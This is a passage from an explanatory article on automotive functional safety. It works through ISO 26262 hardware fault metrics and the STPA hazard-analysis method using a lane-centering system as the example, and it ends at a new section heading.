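To do these calculations for a whole circuit, engineers add numbers to the FMEA. *Development of ECU Hardware for EPS Conforming to Functional Safety (ISO26262)* (Ito, 2016) describes how engineers at the steering supplier JTEKT extended their existing qualitative FMEA of the electronic components. They added each component's failure rate and the diagnostic coverage of its safety mechanism, which turned the FMEA into a *failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis* (FMEDA). From this they calculated three metrics for each safety goal.

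The *single-point fault metric* is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that is neither single-point nor residual:

> Single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) ÷ total rate

The *latent-fault metric* leaves out the single-point and residual faults and measures how much of the rest is not latent:

> Latent-fault metric = 1 − latent rate ÷ (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate)

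Higher values are better for both the single-point fault metric and the latent-fault metric. The safety engineer Stephen Thomas points out in *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* that the single-point fault metric counts faults as safe if they are dangerous only in combination, and suggests this is probably why the standard also has a latent-fault metric.

The *probabilistic metric for random hardware failures* (PMHF) is the average probability per hour, over the item's operating life, that random hardware failures will violate the safety goal. When failure rates are low, it is approximately:

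> PMHF = probability of the top event during the item's life ÷ length of that life in hours

Texas Instruments (2020) lists the targets:

| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | at most 100 FIT | at most 100 FIT | at most 10 FIT |

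According to Das and Taylor, meeting a PMHF target is required for ASIL C and D but only recommended for ASIL B. Nothing comparable applies to ASIL A.

A lane-centering control module might have a total hardware failure rate of 500 FIT. Every dangerous part has some safety mechanism, so there are no single-point faults, but 4 FIT are residual and 30 FIT are latent. The single-point fault metric is 1 − 4 ÷ 500, or 99.2 percent. The latent-fault metric is 1 − 30 ÷ 496, or about 94 percent. Both meet the targets for ASIL D.

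The residual faults contribute 4 FIT to the PMHF. Over a life of 9,500 hours, the figure Das and Taylor use, the chance that a latent fault appears is about 30 × 9,500 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 0.0003. Even if any latent fault disabled the protection against all the other 496 FIT, double failures would add only about 0.14 FIT. The PMHF is therefore a little over 4 FIT, well within the limit of 10.

The control module can account for only part of the failure-rate limit, because the safety goal also depends on sensors and other hardware. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a ready-made control unit rated at 3 FIT, which leaves 7 of the 10 FIT allowed under ASIL D for everything else.

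At exactly 10 FIT, about one car in 10,500 would violate the goal through random hardware failure during 9,500 hours of operation, or about 95 in a fleet of a million. Not all of them would crash, since the failure might happen at walking pace or on an empty road.

ISO 26262 also lets engineers skip the PMHF and evaluate each possible cause of a violation separately. Svancara, Priddy and colleagues (2013) argue for this approach in *Advantages of the Alternative Method for Random Hardware Failures Quantitative Evaluation*, drawing on an ASIL D power-steering project. The chipmaker Infineon confirms that the 2018 edition still offers both methods.

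### How far to trust the numbers

The metrics are less precise than they look. Das and Taylor warn that data on the reliability of electronic components vary widely. The calculation also assumes that each part fails at a constant rate. *SISSA* (2024), a proposed monitoring system for in-car networks, instead uses a "bathtub curve", in which failures are more common when parts are new and again when they wear out. If a car stays on the road much longer than its makers assumed, its parts may reach the wear-out period, when a constant rate would underestimate failures.

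Another weakness of the two percentages is that they can improve while the hardware becomes less dependable. Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, studied a small buffer memory with an error-correcting code. With 16 entries, it had a single-point fault metric of 90.60 percent and a latent-fault metric of 76.62 percent, enough for ASIL B. With 1,024 entries, the figures rose to 97.17 and 87.45 percent, enough for ASIL C.

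But the larger memory also needed more control logic, which the error-correcting code doesn't protect. The number of possible faults in that logic rose from 658 to 17,466. The percentages improved only because the protected memory grew even faster. The PMHF is less prone to this problem because it is an absolute rate, so adding well-protected circuits doesn't lower it.

More detailed analysis can also raise the score of an unchanged circuit. The first, cautious estimate for the 16-entry memory was 85.35 percent, which would have missed the ASIL B target. The higher figure came from automated analysis of how faults spread through the circuit, so it was probably the better one. Still, a supplier has more reason to keep refining an estimate that misses the target than one that meets it. Thomas notes that a similar ratio in IEC 61508 is notorious for "numbers games" and wonders whether the car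 industry will do better.

### Software without failure rates

These calculations exclude the three software causes in the control module's FMEA. Texas Instruments explains that ISO 26262 excludes systematic failures, which include all software faults, from the hardware metrics. The failure rate of a faulty torque algorithm would depend on how often drivers meet the conditions that trigger the error. If the engineers knew those conditions, they would correct the algorithm instead of calculating a rate.

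ISO 26262 therefore regulates how people develop the software, with stricter demands at higher ASILs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the standard's tables, which rate development methods as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each level. In the table on handling errors in the software architecture, for example, graceful degradation (keeping a reduced service running after an error) is the only highly recommended mechanism for ASIL C. For ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended.

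Engineers can still apply FMEA and fault trees to software without probabilities. They can ask what would happen if the torque algorithm gave no result, a late result or a wrong one, and then add protection. For instance, separate software might reject any torque request above a fixed limit. This would prevent a sudden violent turn whatever the error in the algorithm, but not a small, steady pull towards the edge of the lane.

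An ASIL D rating for software reflects the care taken in developing it and does not estimate how often it will fail. More careful development should leave fewer errors, but the standard gives no figure for how many fewer. Das and Taylor warn that analysts who concentrate on probabilities may overlook important systematic failures. For example, a control module could have a correct PMHF of 4 FIT and still contain a software error that appears on every sharp left-hand bend.

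### What counts as a failure

Analysts who use FMEA, fault trees and the hardware metrics assume that the design is safe when every part meets its specification. If the specification itself is dangerous, they have no failure to trace.

The lane-centering FMEA lists a failure in which a control module wrongly detects that the driver is inattentive and disengages. It also lists a control module deactivating too soon, but gives only hardware and software faults as causes. It has no entry for the danger the HAZOP team noticed, in which the system switches itself off as designed while the driver is looking away.

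Likewise, if low sun dazzles a lane camera that meets its specification, the event does not count toward the camera's failure rate. The car could still steer off the road even if the hardware scored 100 percent on both ratios and had a PMHF of zero.

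## How STPA finds unsafe control actions

An STPA analyst doesn't need a failure to start from. The analysis begins with the losses to prevent and works towards the commands that could bring them about, so it can expose a dangerous specification even if every part works. Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the work into four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the constraints that would prevent them.
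2. Draw the control structure.
3. Find the unsafe control actions.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could arise or how a safe command could go wrong on its way.

Older studies number the steps differently. Becker and colleagues use "Step 1" for finding unsafe control actions and "Step 2" for finding their causes, and treat everything earlier as preparation.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

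A system's stakeholders decide which losses the analysis should cover. For a car, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists death or serious injury, damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it, failure to complete the journey, and dissatisfied customers. The anti-theft problem that stranded rental cars on ferries caused failed journeys, so an analyst who considered only crashes, as the Volpe team did, would have had no reason to look for it.

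The analyst next identifies the hazards. For Leveson and Thomas, a hazard must lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings and be something the designers want to prevent altogether. "Aircraft in flight" arguably meets the first condition but not the second, because designers want aircraft to fly. Leveson and Thomas suggest stopping at about seven to ten hazards, because a longer list usually contains unnecessary detail and makes omissions harder to see.

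Analysts can split a broad hazard by asking what they would need to control to prevent it. Leveson and Thomas do this for an aircraft that comes too close to other objects on the ground. For steering, they identify two narrower hazards, which are too little steering to follow the taxiway and steering that takes the aircraft off it. The lane-centering hazards of insufficient and excessive lateral adjustment have the same form. Their broad hazard would be something like "the car leaves its lane without the driver intending it", which would also cover cases where the driver wrongly believes lane centering is on.

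The Volpe team drew up its first list of hazards from experience and a literature search, then revised it during the analysis. The sixth hazard was "absence of lateral control input", meaning that neither the driver nor the system is steering. The team later merged it into the hazard of a bad handover.

The analyst writes a constraint by restating a hazard as something that must not happen, such as "the car must not leave its lane unless the driver intends it to." A second kind of constraint applies if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if the car does leave its lane, the driver or the car must notice and avoid a collision. Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as a second camera, because choosing one this early could rule out a better one.

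### Drawing the control structure

A control structure is a diagram of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands, which STPA calls control actions, to the thing it controls and receives feedback about that thing's state. The controller has a method for choosing commands (its *control algorithm*) and a set of assumptions to base them on (its *process model*). For software these are code and stored values, and for a driver they are judgement and an understanding of what the car is doing.

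Height on the page represents authority. Commands go down and feedback comes up. A simplified control structure for lane centering would contain these loops:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lane-centering control module | Engage, disengage | System status, alerts |
| Driver | Steering system | Turning the steering wheel | Feel of the wheel, view of the road |
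| Control module | Steering system | Torque request | Position in the lane, speed, yaw rate, health of the steering |
| Steering system | Front wheels | Change of angle | Actual angle |

The steering system takes commands from both the driver and the control module. The diagram shows these commands as two arrows into the same box, which prompts the analyst to ask what happens when they conflict. An arrow means only that there will be some way to send the command, not that the controller will send it at the right moment or that the receiving component will carry it out.

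The driver awareness sensors don't fit neatly into a diagram of commands and feedback. They pass information about the driver to the control module, which may disengage in response, but the module has no authority over the driver. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from the ability to trigger a response. For example, a pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from air traffic control but has no authority over it. The diagram can therefore include a third kind of arrow, for information that is neither a command nor feedback. Mislabeling an arrow usually does little harm, since step 4 also covers missing and delayed feedback.

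The Volpe team also drew a block diagram and wrote the list of 24 functions for its HAZOP. A block diagram shows how components connect, and a function list sets out what the system should do. Neither shows which parts of the system have authority over others, or what information each controller needs. In an example from Thomas, engineers break an aircraft down into functions such as controlling its trajectory and its energy, but forget the function of giving the crew indications. Checking each listed function will not reveal the missing one. The lane-centering list similarly left out the status display.

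In STPA, analysts can use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. For example, the driver must steer whenever lane centering is off, so the driver must know when it is off, and the car needs a status display or an alert. An analyst could also forget a responsibility, but a command with no feedback beside it is probably easier to spot on a diagram than a missing line in a list.

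Engineers can draw a control structure before they have chosen any parts. They can label the feedback "position in the lane" without deciding whether it will come from a camera or from magnets in the road, and they can leave the individual sensors until step 4. The structure needs at least one controller, one command and one thing to control. In the lane-centering study, the main command is to adjust the car's sideways position, which could mean a torque request to the steering or a request to brake harder on one side. Not needing a specific design is a clear advantage over a design FMEA, which needs a circuit, but HAZOP and the functional FMEA don't need a specific design either.

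### Four ways a command can be unsafe

An *unsafe control action* is a command that, in a particular context and in worst-case surroundings, will lead to a hazard. The term also covers failing to give a command. There are four types:

| Type | Lane-centering example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The control module doesn't command steering towards the reference path | The car drifts out of its lane |
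| Given | The control module commands steering away from the reference path | The system steers the car out of its lane |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The driver takes over too late after the system disengages | Nobody steers |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The control module keeps steering towards the path for too long | The car overshoots |

A command of the wrong size or in the wrong direction belongs to the second type. The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time, such as a torque request.

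Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. Thomas explains the idea with a timeline. A command needed to prevent a hazard can be absent, be wrong in itself, start outside the required period, or stop outside the required period. Finding every unsafe control action would mark all the boundaries of safe behaviour. However, the proof covers only the types, so an analyst can consider all four and still miss a situation in which a command is dangerous.

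Becker and colleagues used six guidewords instead of the four types, and split them into nine columns, separating "too much" from "too little", "too soon" from "too late", and so on. One guideword covers a command that the controller gives correctly but something else carries out wrongly, a case that belongs to step 4 in the newer scheme. This guideword accounts for six of the study's 48 unsafe control actions, one for each command.

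Becker and colleagues also used the categories to sort 12 complaints that car owners sent to NHTSA about lane-keeping or lane-centering systems. The largest group was about systems that were unavailable or didn't intervene when needed. Twelve complaints are too few to tell us much about how often each type occurs, but they show that the categories can describe events on the road as well as hypothetical ones.

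A well-formed statement of an unsafe control action has five parts, for example:

- **Controller:** the lane-centering control module
- **Type:** gives
- **Control action:** the command to disengage
- **Context:** while the driver isn't paying attention
- **Hazard:** absence of lateral control input

An unsafe control action must specify the context that makes the command dangerous. Disengaging is right if an attentive driver has just pressed the switch, but dangerous if the driver is reading a text message. If a command were dangerous in every context, engineers would leave it out of the design. The context must describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes, because a mistaken belief is a cause and comes under step 4.

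Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the hazard. For example, an alert driver might correct the steering in time, but engineers still do not want the control module to steer the wrong way.

### Testing every combination

An analyst can use the four types to decide what to ask about each command, but not which contexts to consider. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) described the use of STPA up to then as ad hoc, with no rigorous procedure. He proposed breaking the context down into variables, each with a set of possible values. The analyst can then list every combination of values in a *context table* and ask whether it is hazardous to give the command in that context and whether it is hazardous to withhold it.

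If the variables have *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ possible values, the number of contexts is the product:

> Number of contexts = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ

Becker and colleagues adapted this method for a generic lane-centering system. Thomas's variables represent the contents of the controller's model of the world, but a generic system has no specific software to take them from, so the team used variables that describe the outside situation and the requests reaching the system.

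For the steering command, the team chose two variables. The first is whether the movement would take the car towards the reference path or away from it. The second is what the car's other systems are requesting: nothing, movement in the same direction, movement in the opposite direction, or both at once. Together they give eight contexts. The team wrote the direction as δ, for either left or right, so that one table covers both.

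Altogether the team analyzed six control actions, three by the control module and three by the driver:

| Controller | Control action | Contexts in the table | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control module | Adjust the car's sideways position | 8 | 11 |
| Control module | Engage | 8 | 6 |
| Control module | Disengage or suspend | 8 | 10 |
| Driver | Press the switch to engage | 2 | 9 |
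| Driver | Press the switch to disengage | 2 | 9 |
| Driver | Resume steering | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **30** | **48** |

Thirty contexts and nine columns make 270 cells. Some cells are empty because the command is safe there, and others don't apply. These are the two most important columns of the table for the disengage command, from the appendices by Becker and colleagues, with the hazards in plain words:

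| Row | Driver asks to disengage? | Another system asks? | Driver attentive? | Hazard if the module doesn't disengage | Hazard if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | None | Nobody steers |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Impedes the driver | Nobody steers |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Impedes the other system | Nobody steers |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Impedes both | Nobody steers |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | None | Too little steering, unexpected loss of lane centering |
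| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Impedes the driver | None |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Impedes the other system | None |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Impedes both | None |

A separate statement for every hazardous cell would make a long, repetitive list, so the team shortened it with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical expressions. When two combinations have the same result and differ in only one variable, the algorithm merges them and drops that variable, since it doesn't affect the result in that case.

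Rows 1 and 2 of the table differ only in the driver's request, and the last column shows that nobody steers in either case, so they merge into "no other system asks, and the driver is inattentive". Rows 3 and 4 merge in the same way into "another system asks, and the driver is inattentive". These two results differ only in the other system's request, so they merge too. The single unsafe control action left is that the module disengages while the driver is inattentive.

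### What the tables leave out

Like the number of malfunctions in the HAZOP, the total of 48 unsafe control actions means little by itself. Eighteen concern the driver pressing a switch, including pressing it too hard. Only three concern the driver taking back the steering, which is surely more dangerous.

A context table is exhaustive only for the variables included in it. The steering table has no variable for whether the reference path is a good one. If the path ran over a lane marking, the table would class a well-judged movement towards it as safe unless another system was requesting the opposite. The HAZOP and the FMEA had also missed the badly chosen path.

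The final list of unsafe control actions refers to the "lane center" where the table refers to the reference path. Under that wording, following a bad path would count as unsafe, but so would normal driving on a bend, where the path need not be central. The team eventually addressed the problem with a safety requirement that the path must stay within a safe region of the lane.

Clerical mistakes are as easy to make in this step as in a HAZOP. The row labels in the table for the engage command seem to be swapped. As written, the table lists it as hazardous for the system to engage when the driver and the other systems all want it to, and hazardous for it to stay off when none of them do. The final list has the correct version, so somebody either noticed the error or made it only when typing up the table.

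The other difficulty is the size of the tables. Ten variables with two values each would give 1,024 contexts, and a table with nine columns would then have 9,216 cells. Thomas devotes a chapter of his thesis to this problem, and his remedies include starting at a more abstract level, simplifying the logic, and writing rules that fill in large tables quickly. The Volpe team used few variables, which kept the work manageable but allowed gaps like the one about the path.

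### Constraints that conflict

Engineers turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller by inverting it. Thomas gives one form for each type: the controller must give the command in a certain context, must not give it in another, must give it within a certain time, or must stop giving it within a certain time. Three constraints follow from the disengagement table:

- The control module must disengage when the driver asks it to.
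- It must disengage when another vehicle system asks it to.
- It must not disengage while the driver is inattentive.

Each of these is sensible, but the module can't always satisfy all three. Suppose, as in row 2 of the table, that a driver looking at a phone touches the brake pedal, which in some cars suspends lane centering. If the module disengages, nobody is steering. If it keeps steering, it disregards the brake input, which the driver may have made for a good reason.

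Conflicts of this kind are easy to find in a context table because their rows have a hazard in both columns, meaning that neither giving nor withholding the command is safe. Seven of the 30 contexts are conflicts, three in the disengagement table (rows 2 to 4) and four in the steering table. In one of the steering conflicts, the reference path is to the left and another system requests a move to the right. Moving left impedes the other system, while not moving left could let the car drift out of its lane.

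Engineers should look for these rows before they minimise the table. Afterwards, "doesn't disengage when the driver asks" and "disengages when the driver is inattentive" are separate entries in a list of 48, with nothing in their wording to show that both can apply at once.

Row 1 contains a different conflict, between a safety constraint and the specification. The driver is inattentive, and nobody has asked the system to disengage. The table lists disengaging as the only hazardous choice, but the system's specification calls for it at Levels 1 and 2. Nobody would be steering, even though the sensors had correctly detected the inattentive driver and the module had correctly followed its program.

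The driver may not have enough time to take over. Suppose the system disengages five seconds after the alert, as one owner's manual allows, and the driver needs ten seconds to look back at the road. No one would be steering the car for about five seconds, and at 120 km/h it would travel about 167 metres in that time. It might not slow down, because, as Becker and colleagues note, some designs bring the car to a stop in this situation but others leave systems such as adaptive cruise control running.

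The HAZOP identified this danger only because the team listed correct performance as a malfunction. With the context table, nobody has to stretch the definition of a malfunction, because the analyst must fill in the cell for this case like any other. But the result still depends on someone having chosen the driver's attention as a variable. Without it, rows 1 and 5 would be indistinguishable, and the analyst would see an unexpected loss of lane centering with no sign that the driver might be unable to take over.

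The table also understates the case for disengaging. Row 1 lists no hazard for continuing to steer, because none of the study's six hazards covers a car that stays in its lane while nobody watches for a stopped lorry ahead. A system that kept steering indefinitely would make it easier for drivers to stop paying attention, which is presumably part of why manufacturers switch it off. With a broader list of hazards, row 1 would probably have one in both columns too.

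Giving the module another option is better than ranking the constraints, because violating the lower-ranked one would still lead to a hazard. One of the study's requirements is that the system must move to a safe state if the driver doesn't take over within a specified time after an alert. The car could steer to the side of the road and stop if lane centering still works, or stop in its lane if it doesn't. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that stopping in a lane might otherwise count as unsafe, but think it may be preferable to losing lane centering at full speed.

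The driver is still under a constraint to resume steering in time. Engineers can't program a driver as they can a control module. Thomas turns constraints on human operators into procedures, which is reasonable for pilots, who train for them. Car drivers may never open the manual, so the alert has to be clear to someone who hasn't read it. The requirement also doesn't say how long the car should wait. The wait has to be long enough for a distracted driver to look up and take the wheel, but a longer wait means more time with nobody watching the road.

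## How STPA explains unsafe control actions

Engineers who know that the control module might steer too far also need to know why it would. In the fourth step of STPA, analysts look for the reasons and write them up as *loss scenarios*, which Leveson and Thomas define as descriptions of the causal factors that can lead to unsafe control actions and to hazards.

Analysts first add sensors and actuators to the control structure. The sensors produce the feedback, and the actuators, such as the steering motor, carry out the commands. The analysts then work backwards round the loop from each unsafe control action.

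### Round the control loop

One possible cause of an unsafe control action is a flawed control algorithm. The lane-centering module must calculate a safe region, the part of the lane where the car is in no danger of drifting into something. Becker and colleagues list an algorithm that gets this region wrong as one such cause. The module could then steer accurately along a path that runs too close to the next lane. This closely resembles the badly chosen reference path that the HAZOP, the FMEA and the context tables all missed. The algorithm may be flawed because a programmer implemented the specification badly or because the specification is wrong.

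Even a sound algorithm gives bad commands if the process model is wrong. In one of the team's examples, the module mistakes a truck's skid mark for a lane marking. The camera has detected the mark accurately, and the steering command is correct for where the module places the lane, but the car is heading out of the real lane.

A wrong process model always needs a further explanation. According to Leveson and Thomas, the controller may have received wrong information, misinterpreted or ignored correct information, or received it too late or not at all. It may also have had no source for the information.

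For example, if the lane sensors report too seldom, the module may go on steering by an old position. At 120 km/h a car travels about 17 metres in half a second, which may be far enough to enter a bend. Other feedback doesn't exist at all. A torque sensor in the steering wheel detects only the driver's hand, so a driver who holds the wheel while reading a message may produce the same signal as one who is watching the road, and making the sensor more reliable would not fix this. The team's list includes an algorithm that takes an unaware driver's actions as a sign of attention.

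Another controller's commands can conflict with the module's. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, may have a higher priority than lane centering. If the module's algorithm doesn't account for that priority, the module may keep steering left while stability control is turning the car right. The driver can also cause a conflict. In some cars braking suspends lane centering, so a driver who presses the switch to engage it while braking is giving conflicting commands.

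Finally, the module may give the right command but the car may not carry it out. Suppose a car uses its brakes to turn. The module requests more braking on the left, but stability control is already using the brakes in a different pattern, so they can't provide the requested force. The actuator may also respond correctly but have no effect. In an aircraft example from Leveson and Thomas, the wheel brakes come on as commanded but the aircraft doesn't slow down, because its tyres are sliding on a wet runway. Similarly, a car's front wheels could turn on ice while the car keeps going straight.

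To cover security as well, analysts ask at each point whether an attacker could cause the same problem, for example by sending the module false sensor data.

### Where broken parts come in

Component failures do appear in loss scenarios, alongside reasons that involve no failure. Suppose that the car is drifting to the left and the module doesn't steer it back, because its process model has the car in the middle of the lane. The team's causal factors suggest several reasons, to which an engineer might respond in different ways:

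| Why the module has the wrong position | Has a part failed? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A lane sensor has a hardware failure | Yes | A second sensor |
| The connection to the lane sensors cuts in and out | Yes | A better connector, or a check for missing data |
| Electromagnetic interference corrupts the signal | Not necessarily | Shielding, or error-detecting codes |
| The sensors report too seldom | No | More frequent reports |
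| The algorithm goes on using outdated data | No | A limit on the age of the data |
| The module takes a skid mark for a lane marking | No | A comparison with the other marking or a map |
| The module has the wrong width stored for the car | No | A check of the stored values |

The lane-centering FMEA covers the first three rows. It also lists a fault in the algorithm that calculates the car's position, and an analyst could interpret this entry broadly enough to cover most of the other rows. But the entry doesn't specify what the fault might be, so an engineer who read it would not know to look for skid marks.

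Leveson and Thomas warn against stopping at a list like this one. They say the most common mistake in this step is recording single factors, such as "loss of power", instead of scenarios. Analysts who do so can easily overlook how factors combine, and the exercise "essentially reduces to a FMEA". For instance, a skid mark may matter only where the real marking has worn away and the driver is looking elsewhere, yet none of these three conditions looks very alarming in a list.

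### The 1,005 causal factors

By that standard, the Volpe team produced something closer to a list than to a set of scenarios. In fairness, it did the work between July 2015 and October 2016, before the handbook came out. The team applied 26 guidewords, most of them with several sub-headings, to the components and connections in the control structure. Becker and colleagues report 1,005 unique causal factors:

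| Category | Causal factors |
|---|---|
| External disturbances | 312 |
| Interactions with other components in the vehicle | 289 |
| Faulty signals from sensors to controllers | 156 |
| Faulty sensors | 63 |
| Faulty power supply | 40 |
| Software errors | 29 |
| Process-model or calibration flaws | 27 |
| Everything else | 89 |

Disturbances and interactions make up 60 percent of the total, while software errors and process-model flaws make up less than 6 percent. This looks strange for a method that its supporters recommend for software and for accidents in which nothing breaks. The name "interactions" is misleading here, because nearly all of its sub-headings are physical, such as heat, moisture or electrical arcing from a neighbouring part.

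The proportions partly reflect how the guidewords divide causes into separate factors. The appendix has 46 tables, each for a component or a connection, and the physical guidewords apply to nearly all of the hardware. The table for the driver's on/off switch lists 20 causal factors. Fourteen are disturbances or interactions, and all 14 have the same result: the module may not detect whether the driver wants the system on. The table counts moisture from outside the car and moisture from a neighbouring component as separate factors.

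The guidewords for software and process models apply only to controllers. The analysis has two controllers, the control module and the driver, so all 56 factors from these guidewords are in two of the 46 tables. They make up 43 of the 74 factors in the control module's table.

A single software entry can also cover far more than a physical one. For example, an error in the algorithm that calculates torque is one entry, but it might produce too little steering, too much, none, or steering in the wrong direction. If the team had divided this entry as finely as it divided moisture, the software total would be much larger.

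The boundaries between the categories are loose too. The list of guidewords includes "conflicting control action", but the totals have no line for it, presumably because the team recorded nothing under it. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the team found no conflicts, but the appendix lists all the conflicts described earlier under other categories. The team put disregard for a higher-priority system under software errors, the conflict between switch and brake pedal under process-model flaws, and the competing brake requests under interactions.

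### From a scenario to a requirement

In one of the 29 software errors, the algorithm miscalculates how much another system is already moving the car sideways. This causes an unsafe control action, in which the module steers the car towards the reference path but too far. Becker and colleagues give the example of stability control, which makes the car yaw (rotate) when it brakes the wheels on one side. If the module leaves this yaw out of its calculation, it requests too much steering.

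Suppose the car needs to rotate left at 3 degrees per second to return to its path, and braking already provides 2 degrees per second. The module should request only enough steering to provide the remaining 1. If it requests enough for all 3, the car rotates at 5 degrees per second and may cross its lane and leave it on the other side.

The car has a yaw rate sensor, so a complete scenario must also explain why the module doesn't correct the mistake at the next reading. Perhaps stability control doesn't report its braking, and the front wheels have already turned by the time the sensor measures the extra rotation. Perhaps it reports the braking too late. Or the report arrives in time but the algorithm doesn't use it, because the designers assumed the two systems would never act together. The first case would need a new signal, the second a time limit and the third a new algorithm.

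The study requires the module to coordinate its requests for sideways movement with the movement that other systems, such as stability control, provide. If a fault disrupts this coordination, the system must move to a safe state and warn the driver. All three remedies would count as coordination, so the designers would still need the full scenario to choose between them.

Becker and colleagues derived 73 safety requirements. They placed 47 in the *functional safety concept*, the set of requirements that engineers derive from the safety goals during ISO 26262's concept phase. The other 26 fall outside it, including both requirements about coordination, although the team notes that later parts of the standard may capture them. The placement is odd because one of the study's five safety goals is to coordinate steering with other systems.

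The FMEA nearly identifies the same problem. It lists a failure in which stability control's actions are "not communicated" to the lane-centering module, and gives a communication fault as the cause. An engineer might respond by making the connection more reliable, but this would help only if the design included a message reporting those actions and the algorithm used it.

### The same scenario as a fault tree

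To put this scenario into a fault tree, an analyst might choose "lane centering steers the car out of its lane" as the top event. One branch would contain an AND gate whose inputs are "stability control is braking one side of the car" and "the module requests the full correction". Below the second input, an OR gate might join "signal from stability control lost" and "software fault".

The tree records logic better than the prose does. It shows an engineer that both inputs are necessary, and that removing either would block this route to the top event. A prose scenario may not make clear which details matter. If the scenario mentions a wet road, for example, a reader may not know whether the same thing could happen on a dry one. Turning a tree into prose can therefore lose the exact combinations of events, as well as the places where an analyst could enter probabilities.

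Turning a prose scenario into a fault tree tends to lose the reasons behind it. The label "software fault" suggests that the program departs from its specification, but in this scenario the program may follow it exactly. Thomas, who argued for STPA over the older methods in a 2012 report, gives the example of a fault tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system that has a box for the failure of the computer systems and nothing below it. He points out that such a box offers little help to the people who must make the software safe.

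The tree also omits the connection between the two inputs. A car sliding out of its lane may trigger both systems. Suppose stability control acts in one of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and the module requests a large correction in one of every 100. An analyst who treated these as independent would multiply the rates and expect both to happen in one minute in a million. But if stability control almost never acts unless the module is also requesting a large correction, the true figure is close to one minute in 10,000, a hundred times as high. Neither input is a failure, so an analyst who looked only for parts with a shared weakness might miss the link.

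An analyst could avoid these losses by writing "algorithm leaves out yaw from stability control" in one box and the designers' mistaken assumption in another below it. Thomas argues that fault tree analysis gives little guidance for finding such causes, because analysts find them from experience and the tree only documents the result. He adds that the method has no rule for when to stop, and that in practice analysts often stop where the causes become complicated. STPA gives more guidance, since analysts can look for causes at particular places in the control loop. It is less clear that STPA makes it easier to decide when to stop, because analysts can always ask why the designers made that assumption and still have to judge when the scenario is complete.

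### The driver as a controller

STPA treats the driver as a controller, whereas the lane-centering FMEA has no entry for the driver. Becker and colleagues list 13 causal factors for the driver, including several mistaken beliefs. A driver may think that lane centering comes on when the car starts, or that switching off adaptive cruise control also switches off lane centering. If the system disengages because of poor lane markings, the driver may expect it to come back on when the markings improve.

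A designer can address each of these beliefs. For the last one, the car could tell the driver that lane centering will stay off until someone presses the switch. Other entries fit the scheme badly because the team used the same headings for people and machines. Panic appears as a process-model flaw, and alcohol, drugs and lack of sleep appear under "software error".

Engineers at General Motors and researchers at MIT worked on a more suitable procedure for people. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, start with a driver who doesn't brake when the car is parking itself and the computer doesn't react to an obstacle. They first ask what the driver might wrongly believe:

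- **About the system's state:** parking assist is on, when it is really off.
- **About its behaviour:** it is reacting properly and will brake by itself.
- **About the surroundings:** there is no obstacle, or the obstacle isn't in the car's path.

Next, the analysts ask how the driver's belief arose. If parking assist switched itself off, the driver may have missed the change, or may have noticed it without understanding what it meant. A louder alert might help in the first case but probably not in the second. The analysts also distinguish between drivers who hold a false belief and drivers who know they are unsure. A driver who is sure there is no pedestrian behind the car has no reason to look, whereas one who knows they can't tell may check.

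Then, to find causes other than mistaken beliefs, the analysts suppose that all the driver's beliefs are correct and ask why the driver might still not brake. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works during automatic parking, may decide to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to act.

France applied the method to four designs of parking assist in a 2017 MIT thesis. The slides by Green and colleagues also compare four designs, and give the number of unsafe control actions for each:

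| What the computer does | Driver's unsafe control actions | Computer's unsafe control actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Steers, brakes, changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| All of these, and reacts to objects and events | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The computer's number of unsafe control actions rises as it takes over more of the work, but the driver's number hardly changes. The counts don't include how likely each action is, so they don't show that the most automated design is the most dangerous. They do suggest that engineers still need to include the driver in the analysis when the computer is doing the parking.

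Writing "driver error" in a fault tree gives an analyst an event to count but little idea of what to change. Thomas objects that treating an action as either right or wrong hides the reason for it. A person may face two conflicting procedures, lack the information that a procedure requires, or correctly follow an unsafe procedure. His collision avoidance tree includes an air traffic controller who mistakes an alert for a false alarm, but it does not show why. If the system had produced many false alarms before, the mistake would be understandable, and the remedy would be to reduce the false alarms. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) likewise ask why unsafe behaviour may seem appropriate to a person at the time, using the example of the pilots of Air France flight 447.

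The weakness of this approach is that engineers are largely guessing at what drivers believe. The questions help them think of plausible mistakes, but not measure how common each one is. An analyst can record that some drivers expect cruise control and lane centering to switch off together, but would need a study of real drivers to find out whether one in ten expects this or one in a thousand.

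## Hazards that arise while every component works

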